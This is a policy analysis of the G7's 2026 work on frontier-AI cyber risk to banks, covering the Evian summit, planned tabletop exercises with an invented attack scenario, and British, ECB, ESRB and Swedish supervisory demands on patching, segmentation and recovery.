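The leaders spent more time on AI than their one paragraph suggests. On the last day they held a working lunch of about 110 minutes with the chief executives of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"*, 2026). According to Kirton, this was the second time G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

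The discussion included nine G7 leaders (two of them from the EU), five from partner countries and twelve executives, so each person would have had about four minutes to speak. Its official title was about the safe and rapid adoption of AI, but *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) says the US restriction on foreign users "loomed large".

Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, raised the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, including finance. The Japanese summary does not mention any agreement on it.

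Macron's closing remarks, in the G7 Research Group's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), are the fullest public account of the results. Macron said that frontier models needed better regulation to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. But he said the answer could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies", which sounds like a polite objection to the American order. He said the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about AI's effects on security. Ministers were to finalise this work at a meeting in September.

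The lunch produced a plan for more talks and a rough agenda for them. It did not settle who would get access to the strongest models or what AI companies would have to tell governments about the flaws they find. The leaders published no text from the lunch. As host, Macron had an interest in announcing a success, so "agreed" may overstate what the others had accepted.

### How researchers graded the summit

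The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto judged the results in several ways, and its authors don't entirely agree. For *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), analysts wrote down goals before the summit and then looked for matching passages in the leaders' documents. Digital matters scored 72%, a B−, compared with an average of 64% across all subjects.

| Digital goal | Grade |
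|---|---|
| Protect children online | A+ |
| Adopt post-quantum cryptography safely, especially in finance | A− |
| Strengthen cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks | B |
| Develop safe and reliable AI | B− |
| Invest in energy for AI | F |

The B covers the request that finance ministers discuss AI and the sentence on cybersecurity agencies. These grades measure how closely the leaders' words matched goals the analysts chose, not how much effect the words would have. Without the A+ for children's safety, the digital average would be 67.5%.

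Kirton gave the summit as a whole an A−, but was much harsher on AI. In the full assessment of 29 July, Kirton counted only ten AI commitments, all on children's safety, and found no reaffirmation of the 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The 70 were almost half of all the commitments made at Kananaskis, while the ten were about 6% of the 172 made at Evian.

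This probably goes slightly too far, because the request to the expert group, though weak, is about AI. Kirton may have counted it under economic growth. Such counts also depend on judgement. On 18 June Kirton counted 182 commitments, including 21 in the growth statement, but by late July the count for that statement had fallen to 16.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues instead that Evian's substance more than made up for its smaller number of digital commitments. Bitter offers thin evidence for this, relying largely on the executives' presence, reports of the trusted partners scheme and an agreement to share data and use common standards for assessing AI models. The words Bitter quotes about data and standards are not in the growth statement, so they did not strengthen the expert group's mandate.

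### Do G7 countries keep such promises?

Their record is fairly good, at least by the G7 Research Group's measure. For each summit, the group selects about 20 commitments and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. It averages the scores and converts them to percentages:

compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100%

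At Kananaskis, the leaders promised to promote quantum-resilient security for data and communications. Six members scored +1 on this commitment, and France and Japan scored 0. The average of 0.75 converts to 88%. Members score 0 for only making a start, so the G7 would have received 50% even if all eight had done no more than that.

The figures below come from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

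| Commitment | Summit | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Counter malicious cyber activities | Apulia, 2024 | 100% |
| Ensure price and financial stability | Apulia, 2024 | 94% |
| All 20 assessed | Apulia, 2024 | 92% |
| Promote quantum-resilient security | Kananaskis, 2025 | 88% |
| Support AI adoption by small firms | Kananaskis, 2025 | 88% |
| All 20 assessed | Kananaskis, 2025 | 80% |

Over the long run, compliance with the 22 digital commitments the group has assessed has been 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects (*G7 France*).

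These scores suggest that the G7 will probably do what the leaders asked in June, but vague promises are easier to keep. One meeting between finance ministers and a few technology companies might be enough for a full score on the promise to "further discuss". The lowest score from Kananaskis, 31%, was for a promise that required members to produce something specific, a roadmap with minimum criteria for trade in critical minerals. The researchers also score what governments do rather than the results, so a government can fully comply without making banks safer.

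Evian has no compliance score yet. If the group keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish the final report shortly before the 2027 summit. The group may not select the AI paragraph as one of the commitments it assesses.

### Was unity worth the delay?

Macron called the summit "a moment of unity", and there is a reasonable case for putting unity first. An open quarrel would have made it harder to cooperate in the expert group, which the US Treasury co-chairs. Trump had left the 2025 summit early, and European officials had doubted beforehand that Evian would produce joint statements on the most contentious subjects. Five days before the AI lunch, the United States had cut its allies off from two of the strongest models. All the leaders still stayed to the end and signed the same paragraph on frontier AI, and the allies kept talking to Washington about access.

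Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says France achieved about as much as anyone could have expected, but well short of what the world needs. France kept subjects off the agenda if the United States would not engage on them, including financial stability and broad rules for digital technology. The leaders therefore did not address the need for stronger public limits on AI development, or many countries' wish to control how they use American and Chinese technology.

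In June the leaders also sent the question back to the finance ministers, asking them to keep discussing it. The ministers had been able to leave the hardest political choices to the leaders in May.

The dispute with Washington explains why the leaders promised neither access nor regulation, but not why they set no date for the expert group. A date for a report on best practices would hardly have provoked the United States, and the leaders did set dates on other subjects. They asked ministers to assess progress on children's online safety by the end of 2026, and aimed to reduce dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to under 60% by 2030.

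Chatham House suggests that France could have published additional declarations with the other members and partner countries, without asking the United States to sign. These would have done little to secure access to the models, because the models are American. But the other six countries can agree without the United States on how quickly their banks should install an emergency patch.

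## What did finance ministers do after the summit?

The G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks in Bangkok on 15 October 2026, according to Katayama. The French presidency's statement on the same meeting mentioned only a discussion of the risks and how to prepare for them. As of 17 October, officials had not announced a date for the exercises. The larger G20 had met in between and produced one vague clause on AI and cyber risk.

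### From Evian to Asheville

Two weeks after the summit, Katayama described a G7 project more specific than anything in the leaders' text. In an interview reported in Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she said banks "need to decide the order of priority for fixing their systems" because advanced models may find more flaws than a bank can repair. The G7 would discuss criteria for setting these priorities. She gave measures against deposit outflows and money laundering as examples of critical areas.

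If a model finds 400 serious flaws in a bank's software and staff can repair 20 a week, the work takes 20 weeks. Whether the program that handles withdrawals is exposed for one week or nearly five months depends on the order of repairs. Common criteria for setting that order would also help a bank that operates in several G7 countries, since each supervisor might otherwise want a different system repaired first. The G7's cyber agencies had given similar advice in May.

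The G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, with the United States presiding. Andrew Bailey had just warned them about frontier AI in the FSB's letter, in which he also asked authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models.

The G20 finance ministers hardly took up cyber risks from frontier AI. The word "cyber" appears once in the 17 paragraphs of the G20 (2026) chair's statement. In the fifth paragraph, the ministers welcome investment in AI and recognise the importance of addressing "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". The same sentence ends with "leveraging AI-enabled innovation to strengthen cyber resilience", which presents AI as a tool for defenders. The ministers also mention fraudsters who use AI, but not frontier models, joint exercises or hackers who use AI.

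Most of the other passages on AI are about growth. The ministers expect economies that embrace AI responsibly to lead, and they look forward to a Financial Stability Board paper on responsible adoption. Company representatives joined the meeting, but they were there to discuss growth led by the private sector.

China's objections prevented a joint statement. *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* (Brown, 2026) reports that the disputed language included a passage on large trade surpluses. According to a footnote to the chair's statement, China objected to four paragraphs: one on the world economy and current wars, two on trade imbalances and one on debt relief. China did not object to any of the passages on AI, so its objections don't explain why those passages are so thin.

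Reluctance to discuss weaknesses in front of China had already limited the FSB's cyber work, and it may be a better explanation here. The G7 meeting in Bangkok was therefore the better test of whether finance ministers would take any joint action.

### What the ministers agreed in Bangkok

The G7 and G20 finance ministers and central bank governors each met in Bangkok on 15 October, alongside the IMF's annual meetings. Katayama told reporters the next day that the G20 meeting had been worthwhile because almost everyone came in person, according to *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」* (春夏冬, 2026).

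The fullest account of the exercises comes from a Reuters report, which Colliander summarises. Katayama said the ministers had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, an idea their deputies had already discussed. A Japanese finance ministry official added that the exercises would simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond. The authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial firms might take part, depending on the scenario.

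The Financial Times had also reported that the G7 might hold such exercises. The Italian news agency Radiocor wrote that the statement from the G7 presidency only partly confirmed this. In the passage Radiocor quotes, the ministers and governors "discussed" the impact of frontier models on cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen collective preparedness. The passage includes no decision and no mention of exercises. The rest of Radiocor's coverage of the statement is about the world economy and support for Ukraine.

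Both accounts can be true. Ways to strengthen preparedness could easily include exercises, and a host may leave a decision out of a short summary while officials are still working out the details. But Katayama had also gone further than the official text in May, and the official who supplied the details works for her. The Financial Times report makes the plan more likely to have been real, though Radiocor describes it as a possibility. The G7 was therefore probably planning exercises, but it is less certain that all seven ministers had formally approved them.

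All the members had negotiated the May communiqué and accepted every sentence, but the French presidency issued its own account of the Bangkok discussion, which does not commit the other members to anything. But the ministers in Bangkok specifically discussed preparedness for frontier AI, whereas the communiqué had promised better preparedness for cyber incidents in general.

The Bangkok discussion satisfied the G7 leaders' June request that ministers "further discuss" AI. The leaders also wanted technology companies involved, but neither Katayama's remarks nor the quoted parts of the French statement show whether any AI company took part.

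### How a tabletop exercise works

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA noted on 17 October that the G7 had not published the exercises' dates, length or scenarios. However, such exercises follow a fairly standard format.

Organisers first choose what to test, such as how quickly seven central banks can agree on a public statement, then write a scenario and divide it into stages. During the exercise, a facilitator tells the participants what has supposedly happened, gives them limited time to decide what to do, and then reveals the next development. Some of the information is incomplete or wrong, as it would be in a real attack. Observers write down who decided what, how long it took and where people disagreed. Afterwards everybody discusses what went wrong.

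Nobody attacks a real system during the exercise. Participants may call phone numbers to check that they work, but if they decide to halt trading, actual trading continues.

According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026), the authorities had already practised for a large cyberattack across all G7 countries in the May exercise. An exercise on frontier AI would teach them little more if it only replaced the hackers in that scenario with AI agents. Organisers would need to design the scenario around the ways AI makes attacks worse. For example, attackers could break into many banks at once through a flaw that has no patch, leaving officials an hour for decisions that used to take a day.

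### A hypothetical attack on 60 banks

The following scenario and its figures are invented. Sixty banks in the G7 countries use the same payment program. Attackers have used an AI model to find a zero-day in it, and their AI agents are breaking into one bank after another.

| Paris time | What participants learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Two banks in Japan and one in France can't send payments | Is this one incident, and who alerts the other countries? |
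| 09:00 | Attackers are inside 11 banks and enter three more every hour. A patch will take 24 hours | Should the other 49 banks disconnect the program? |
| 14:00 | Depositors are withdrawing money, and a rumour says one bank is insolvent | Who speaks to the markets, and what do they say? |
| 09:00 on Wednesday | The patch is ready | Which banks reconnect first, and who checks that they are safe? |

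At 07:00 in Paris it is 15:00 in Tokyo and 01:00 in Washington. Japanese officials know of two failures and French officials of one, so neither group has much reason to suspect an attack on the whole system. If their procedures require an alert only after banks in two countries have been unable to make payments for two hours, the alert goes out at 09:00, after the attackers have entered six more banks.

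The second decision is the hardest. Assume that a bank needs five days to rebuild its systems after a break-in, while a bank that disconnects in time loses only one day of payments. If the 49 untouched banks disconnect at 09:00, the total loss is:

11 × 5 + 49 × 1 = 104 bank-days

If nobody disconnects, the attackers reach the last bank after about 16 hours, well before the patch is ready, and the loss is 60 × 5 = 300 bank-days. Even a three-hour discussion raises the loss from 104 to 140 bank-days, because the attackers hit nine more banks in the meantime.

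But the attack might stop by itself, for example because the other banks have configured the program differently. The loss would then be only 55 bank-days without any disconnections, and disconnecting the 49 banks would have wasted another 49. If *p* is the chance that the attack spreads to all of them, waiting has an expected loss of 55 + 245*p* bank-days. When *p* is 20%, this equals the 104 bank-days lost by disconnecting the banks at once. On these figures, the banks should disconnect as soon as officials think the chance of a general attack is above 20%, without waiting to be sure.

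The calculation leaves out how depositors would react. They may be more frightened if 60 banks stop payments on the same morning than if 11 do, even if the outage is short and deliberate. Technical staff can estimate *p*, but ministers and governors should weigh it against a possible loss of confidence. They also need to decide together, because a German bank that disconnects can't pay an Italian bank that stays connected.

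At 14:00 they have 90 minutes before the New York Stock Exchange opens. The central banks would normally speak about emergency lending, the supervisors about the banks' condition and the market authorities about any halt in trading. Most of all, they need one message that all seven countries can repeat, such as that the problem is technical and the affected banks still have enough capital. They should say this only if supervisors have checked, because if it turns out to be false on Wednesday, people won't believe the next reassurance. They would also be wise not to name the program until the other banks have disconnected it, since naming it might prompt more attackers to look for the flaw.

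On Wednesday, a repaired bank still can't do much if other banks refuse its payments for fear of infection. The authorities have to agree on what counts as proof that a system is clean and which banks reconnect first. A bank that settles payments for 20 smaller ones should probably reconnect before a larger bank that serves only its own customers.

### When private banks should join

Officials could play the 07:00 and 14:00 stages alone, with an organiser answering for the banks. Those stages mainly test whether authorities can contact each other and agree on a message.

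Including real banks and the software's maker would make a large difference in the other two stages, because without them the exercise could end with a decision that nobody can carry out. For example, officials may assume that a bank can disconnect the program in ten minutes, when the bank's staff know that it takes six hours or that the same program also pays out wages.

There are also reasons to leave banks out. A bank may not want to describe its weaknesses in front of its supervisor and competitors. Banks that take part also learn how the authorities would act in a crisis, which could give them an advantage over banks that don't. Officials could practise alone first, then invite banks to the second round after correcting their own most obvious mistakes.

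### How the results change a crisis manual

A crisis manual lists who does what in an emergency. The most useful result of an exercise is often a small correction to the manual. In the scenario above, officials in Washington might take 50 minutes to answer because it is one in the morning and the manual has only an office number. The revised manual would add a night number and a deputy's name.

Other corrections specify who is responsible. "Authorities should coordinate their communication" is good advice but too vague to follow at 14:00 with the markets about to open. A better instruction might be that the central bank of the country where the first bank failed sends the others a draft within 30 minutes, and that they have 15 minutes to object. The next exercise can then test whether 30 minutes is realistic.

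The Japanese official's account suggests that the G7 wants this kind of result. But outsiders may never see the corrections, just as they never saw the results of the May exercise.

### What a tabletop exercise can't test

Tabletop exercises are good at finding coordination problems. They can show that two authorities each expect the other to call the software's maker, or that a lawyer has to approve a warning before it goes abroad. They can also test how allies cooperate when one government knows more than it is allowed to share, as happened with the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

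Tabletop exercises can't show whether a bank's backups work, whether its staff would notice an intruder or whether a patch would crash its payment system. To find out, the bank has to restore a system from its backups, hire people to attack its network or install the patch on a test copy. If a bank's representative says that recovery takes four hours, the exercise continues on that basis, even if it would take four days.

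The exercises reported by the Financial Times cannot measure how dangerous an AI model is, although Radiocor describes this as their purpose, because the organisers decide how fast the attackers move. If the scenario has an AI agent breaking into three banks an hour, participants learn what would follow from that speed, but not whether any existing model can attack that fast. Britain's AI Security Institute tests that separately.

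Some headlines overstated the plan. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that G7 ministers were discussing simulation exercises to prepare banks for AI threats, while its headline called them "stress tests". A stress test normally examines whether each bank could withstand a given shock, but nothing in Katayama's description suggests that individual banks would receive a result.

Participants also know that the crisis isn't real. In an exercise, a minister may agree within ten minutes to close a market, but hesitate for three hours when the decision could cost investors billions. The hardest decisions are therefore likely to take longer in a real crisis, and organisers should treat a fast time in an exercise as the best case.

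### The digital ministers' statement of 20 October

Five days after Bangkok, the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people on the internet. They had already made secure AI one of their priorities in May, according to Digital Watch. The meeting produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, which included creating a high-level expert group as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

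The proposed group was still only an option, and it appeared in a chair's statement, which binds the other members less than a negotiated text. Macron had said at Evian that ministers would finalise a platform on AI security in September. If the group is part of the same work, that work was still unfinished a month later.

A new group would overlap with the Cyber Expert Group and the cyber agencies' working group. All three could ask the same few AI companies for the same warnings, and a company might not know which group to contact first. Small ministries would also have to find experts for a third set of meetings.

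The new group would be worth having if it dealt with the models themselves. The finance track's experts are badly placed to consider what a company should tell governments before releasing a model. A high-level group could settle that and pass the relevant information to the Cyber Expert Group, which would work out what it means for banks. Without this division of labour, the new group would mostly be another place to discuss the problem.

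France also published a broader appeal on 9 November, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026). The signatories reaffirm in its opening a shared responsibility for developing safe and useful advanced AI. The opening mentions neither the G7 nor banks, so the appeal is not evidence of progress on the finance ministers' mandate.

### The mandate in December 2026

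Neither the ministers in May nor the leaders in June set a deadline, so nothing is formally late. The exercises are the most concrete addition since the Evian summit, but two days after the Bangkok meeting officials had not announced a date for them, according to EconoTimes. The expert group's work on information sharing and best practices is harder to judge, because much of it may never become public.

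Officials may also have done more by December than they have announced, since the Bank of Canada published its notice of the May exercise ten weeks after the exercise ended. But they had little time to prepare a full exercise before the end of the year. At its usual pace, the expert group would meet about once between Bangkok and 31 December, and its last two exercises were more than two years apart. A first, smaller exercise in 2027 is more likely, perhaps with only the finance ministries and central banks.

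By then the United States will hold the G7 presidency, so it will have a large say in whether the exercises take place and whether they include the banks. The US Treasury has said it wants more practical cooperation through the expert group, which is encouraging. The Asheville statement is less encouraging because it treats AI mainly as a source of growth, though a much larger group of countries had to agree on its wording.

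## What have national and European authorities asked of banks?

Banks' obligations come from national and EU law, and authorities have mostly responded to frontier AI by applying existing rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most specific demand, telling the largest euro-area banks to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October 2026. British authorities issued guidance, the European Systemic Risk Board issued a warning, and Sweden's supervisor began on-site reviews. None of this depended on the Paris communiqué, and the British guidance came out three days before the ministers met.

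### Britain's joint statement

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, published their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* on 15 May. They said firms should be taking active steps on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery. Boards should understand the risks well enough to set a direction, and spending decisions should reflect the danger from systems that manufacturers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

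In a footnote, the authorities said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still sees the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Those rules are binding, and they require a bank to decide how long an important service such as payments can be down before the harm becomes intolerable, and to stay within that limit. A bank that takes a month to install an emergency patch may breach these rules if an attack then stops payments for longer than the limit, even though the delay doesn't breach the joint statement.

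On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about frontier AI, again without new rules or expectations. Firms discussed "harness engineering", meaning the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its output useful and safe (Regulation Tomorrow (2026)). They also reported that using newer models had improved their own search for vulnerabilities.

Binding British rules may follow. The Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, plan to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026). The Bank has also become more worried since the summer. It judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, partly because AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated.

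### Rebuilding a bank from "bare metal"

The most demanding British idea is that key firms should have to be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", or empty machines, after a successful attack. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this as a question in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June.

After an ordinary failure, a bank can usually restart its machines and restore lost data from a backup. That isn't safe after a serious break-in, because the attackers may have altered the operating system or administrators' tools. Staff have to wipe or replace the machines, install the operating system from a trusted copy, add the bank's programs and settings, and load the data last. They also need a backup from before the break-in, so they have to reconstruct later transactions from other records. If the attackers got in through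 a zero-day, the rebuilt system will have the same flaw, so the bank has to block that route before reconnecting the system.

Breeden also raised two alternatives. A firm could keep a completely separate system to switch to, or one bank could take over another's basic functions during an outage, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. All three options are expensive. A separate system costs money every year even if the firm never uses it, and a copy that runs the same software as the original may be vulnerable to the same exploit.

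These questions were open in June, but by 15 October the Bank of England was working with banks on deeper recovery plans, according to Colliander's summary of a Reuters report. Breeden said that day that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks. The Bank's *Speeches* page lists no speech by Breeden that month, so the remarks are known from press reports. They describe work in progress rather than a requirement.

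### What EU law already required

The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that has applied since January 2025 and binds financial firms directly, without national laws to implement it. It requires banks, insurers, payment firms and others to identify and manage risks in their technology, report serious incidents, test their defences and control risks from suppliers. It covers AI-enabled attacks without mentioning them, because the duties are the same whether a person or an AI model finds a flaw.

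Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, used DORA as the basis for a letter to bank chief executives on 7 July. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) called the change a long-term shift rather than a risk "tied to any single tool", and did not name Mythos. Each bank had to assess its exposure and send its supervisors a plan with concrete measures, people responsible for them, resources and timelines. The short-term priorities are faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. Longer-term work includes replacing old systems and improving recovery.

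The letter is a supervisory demand based on binding law, but Buch offers the specific actions in its technical annex "for consideration". A bank can choose another way to protect an old system, though it would have trouble explaining to its supervisors why it had no plan for that system. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

Buch also freed up some time for banks. The ECB moved the deadline for its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. This is sensible because the staff who answer a supervisor's questions are often the ones who install patches.

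Open models as capable as Mythos Preview could arrive before the October deadline for the plans, and the repairs come after the plans. Breeden said that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. Counting from Anthropic's disclosure on 7 April, comparable open models would arrive between early August and early December.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

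The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, and its members include central banks and supervisors. It adopted its warning on 25 June and later published it on the same day as the ECB's letter. In June it also raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

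A warning does not oblige banks to act. It is also weaker than the ESRB's other instrument, a recommendation, whose recipients must act or explain why they haven't. But supervisors can use the warning to decide what to examine, and the ESRB plans to reassess the danger every quarter.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is blunter than the G7's text. The board thinks attackers will probably gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, and that there would be "no fully effective mitigation framework" if many institutions were hit at once. It also describes imbalances between countries with leading AI companies and those without, between attackers and defenders, and between rich and poorly equipped financial firms. The last is a problem for everyone because attackers can get into a shared system through the weakest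 firm.

The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets backed the warning. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that they are working with national authorities to clarify what supervisors expect under existing law. Germany's BaFin has also warned about AI-enabled threats and assigned more staff and resources to cyber supervision, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

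Banks depend on their suppliers to patch the products they buy. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It applies in full from December 2027. Until then, a bank whose supplier is slow to write a patch has to rely mainly on its contract.

### Sweden's inspections

Sweden is outside the euro area, so the ECB's letter doesn't cover banks supervised by Sweden's Finansinspektionen, but DORA does. In May Finansinspektionen found that many financial firms failed to meet DORA's requirements, after examining 50 banks, insurers, payment institutions and trading venues. Colliander reports that the shortcomings included problems with firms' plans for continuity, crises and recovery.

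On 29 September the supervisor announced a further review of how firms protect themselves against advanced AI models, which would include visits to firms. Erik Wingstrand, who heads its supervision of technology risks, said firms were taking the subject very seriously.

The May finding came about 16 months after DORA began to apply, so a binding rule had not been enough to make the plans adequate. It also concerns the preparation that matters most once attackers are inside a bank's systems. Inspectors will learn more by asking a bank to restore a system in front of them than by reading its plan, though visits take time and a supervisor can't visit every bank at once.

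### The United States, Canada and Japan

In the United States, the best-known step was the private warning that Bessent and Powell gave bank chiefs in April, which created no new duty. The 2021 rule on reporting cyber incidents is binding but covers only what a bank does after an attack. In a letter that doesn't bind the Treasury or the banks, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked Bessent for stronger supervision, more oversight of suppliers and better sharing of threat information. She requested answers by 16 June and also criticised cuts at the cybersecurity agency CISA (Traders Union's *Warren presses Treasury on financial sector cyber defenses amid AI attack risks* (2026)).

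The Canadian supervisor's July warning and Katayama's proposed working group in Japan created no new duties either.

American and Canadian officials also joined a statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies on 22 June. CISA and the cybersecurity directorate of the National Security Agency signed for the United States. The statement is advice for business leaders in general, not only banks. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* lists five recommended actions: reduce the number of exposed systems, patch faster, deal with old systems, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. The agencies called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" and told leaders to assume breaches will happen.

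### How the technical demands compare

The British, ECB and Five Eyes texts overlap a great deal. The ECB's is the most detailed.

| Demand | FCA joint statement | Buch's ECB letter | Five Eyes, as reported by Digital Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | More quickly, more often and at scale | At scale, starting with the most exposed systems | One of the five actions |
| Asset inventory | Outside software and services | All technology, including open-source components | Not one of the five actions |
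| Access controls | "Effective access management" | Minimum permissions and multi-factor login | Strong authentication and regular reviews of permissions |
| Segmentation | Network security in general | Yes, and in fine detail where feasible | Less external connectivity |
| Supplier oversight | Yes, including open-source software | Yes, with banks "fully accountable" | Not one of the five actions |
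| Tested recovery | Quick response and recovery | Regular tests, including zero-day scenarios | Tested plans and trained teams |

An asset inventory is a list of every machine and program a bank uses, including the components inside them. It shortens the patch window without making any patch riskier. Suppose the bank that needs 30 days to patch spends 8 days finding every copy of the faulty program, 12 days testing the patch and 10 days waiting for a night when it can restart the system. A good inventory might cut the search to 1 day, and more frequent maintenance nights might cut the wait to 3. The bank would then finish in 16 days with the same tests. Keeping the list accurate is tedious, and the list would be useful to an attacker who stole it.

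Access controls limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login or a compromised program. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, but it doesn't stop an exploit that bypasses the login. In Verizon's latest annual report on data breaches, unpatched software was the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in 19 years, ahead of stolen passwords (American Banker). The figures for financial firms run only to October 2025, so this shift began before Mythos. Giving each program only the permissions it needs is more useful against an exploit, because an attacker who takes over a program that can read one database can't use it to read the others.

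Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. If attackers enter through a website for loan brokers, they still need another way into the payment system. Segmentation works against flaws that nobody knows about yet, so it is one of the better defenses against a model that finds zero-days. But old systems often depend on undocumented connections, and blocking the wrong one can stop payments.

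Supplier oversight matters because a bank can't patch a program that someone else runs. Buch wants banks to check whether their suppliers are ready for a faster flow of patches, and to make sure contracts cover emergency changes. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to accept whatever terms a big cloud provider offers. That is a good argument for supervisors to deal with such providers directly.

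Testing recovery plans reduces the damage from break-ins that no patch could have stopped, though it doesn't prevent any break-ins. The ECB suggests exercises in which attackers use a zero-day vulnerability to compromise much of a bank at once, or in which a cloud service fails. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and some risk to live systems, since a realistic test can go wrong.

### The danger of patching in a hurry

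In an earlier example, once attackers need only a day to write an exploit, the bank would have to patch within 6 days to keep its exposure at 5 days per flaw. The search takes 1 day and the wait takes 3, which leaves 2 days for testing instead of 12.

The ESRB says that if too many critical patches arrive at once, banks may have to either leave themselves exposed or test less and risk an outage. Breeden cited the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update as an example of patching that caused disruption.

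A rough calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Assume that testing takes 10 days and catches every fault, that a break-in stops the bank for 5 days, and that 2% of untested patches stop it for 1 day. If *q* is the chance of a break-in on each day without the patch, the expected losses are:

install at once: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 days of outage

test first: 10 × *q* × 5 = 50*q* days of outage

The two are equal when *q* is 0.04%. For an internal system with a daily risk of 0.01%, the bank should test first. For an internet-facing system with a daily risk of 0.1%, it should install the patch immediately, because waiting costs two and a half times as much. Better AI tools for attackers raise *q*, so more systems need the patch immediately. This supports the ECB's advice to start with the systems that outsiders can reach, and is a reason not to impose one deadline for every system.

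However, the calculation treats each bank separately. If 100 banks skip their tests and install the same faulty patch on the same morning, their systems all go down without an attack. Banks can reduce this danger by installing a patch on a few machines first and waiting some hours before continuing. Supervisors could also ask banks that share a critical program to patch it in groups, though this would leave the last group exposed a little longer.

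### What could become G7 best practice?

The authorities agree closely enough for the G7 Cyber Expert Group to write a useful common list. It could include a complete inventory of software components, a repair schedule that starts with exposed systems, a plan for every unsupported system and a recovery test that assumes a zero-day. Officials already use one another's work. Buch's annex, for example, refers banks to the British joint statement, Canadian guidance and the Five Eyes statement. The ECB's comparison of bank plans would also be useful to the group, if the ECB removes the banks' names.

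Neither the British statement nor the ECB's letter gives a maximum time for an emergency patch. The G7 could avoid the problem of a single deadline by agreeing on what to measure, such as how long, in hours, a bank takes to find every copy of a faulty component and how long it takes to rebuild its payment system. Supervisors in different countries could then compare their banks before deciding what is fast enough.

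Authorities will find it harder to agree on recovery. Britain is considering whether to require costly rebuilding from bare metal or separate backup systems, while the ECB wants banks to test backup and recovery regularly but doesn't specify either method. A bank that operates in London and Frankfurt could satisfy one supervisor and still have to build something new for the other.

AI defences involve a tension between speed and human oversight. The British authorities want firms to consider automated defences that work at a similar speed to the attacks. The ECB also encourages such tools, but with prior assessment and human oversight. A tool that must wait 20 minutes for approval to cut off a server is too slow against an attacker who moves to other machines within half an hour. Without the approval step, though, it may disconnect a payment system because of a false alarm. A shared approach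 could let tools isolate an employee's laptop without approval but require it for anything that settles payments.

The sharpest disagreement is over access to the models. The ESRB wants timely access for the EU and argues that opening models only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the single market in finance. European supervisors are encouraging banks to consider AI tools, but banks could lose them suddenly because the US government can still cut off foreign users, as it did in June.

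Any common standard would also have more legal force in some countries than in others. If the G7 recommended patching exposed systems within three days, the ECB could use that deadline when judging whether a bank complies with DORA, while a country that relies on voluntary guidance could let its banks decide whether to follow it. Governments with binding rules may prefer vague wording, because the burden of a precise standard would fall mainly on their banks.
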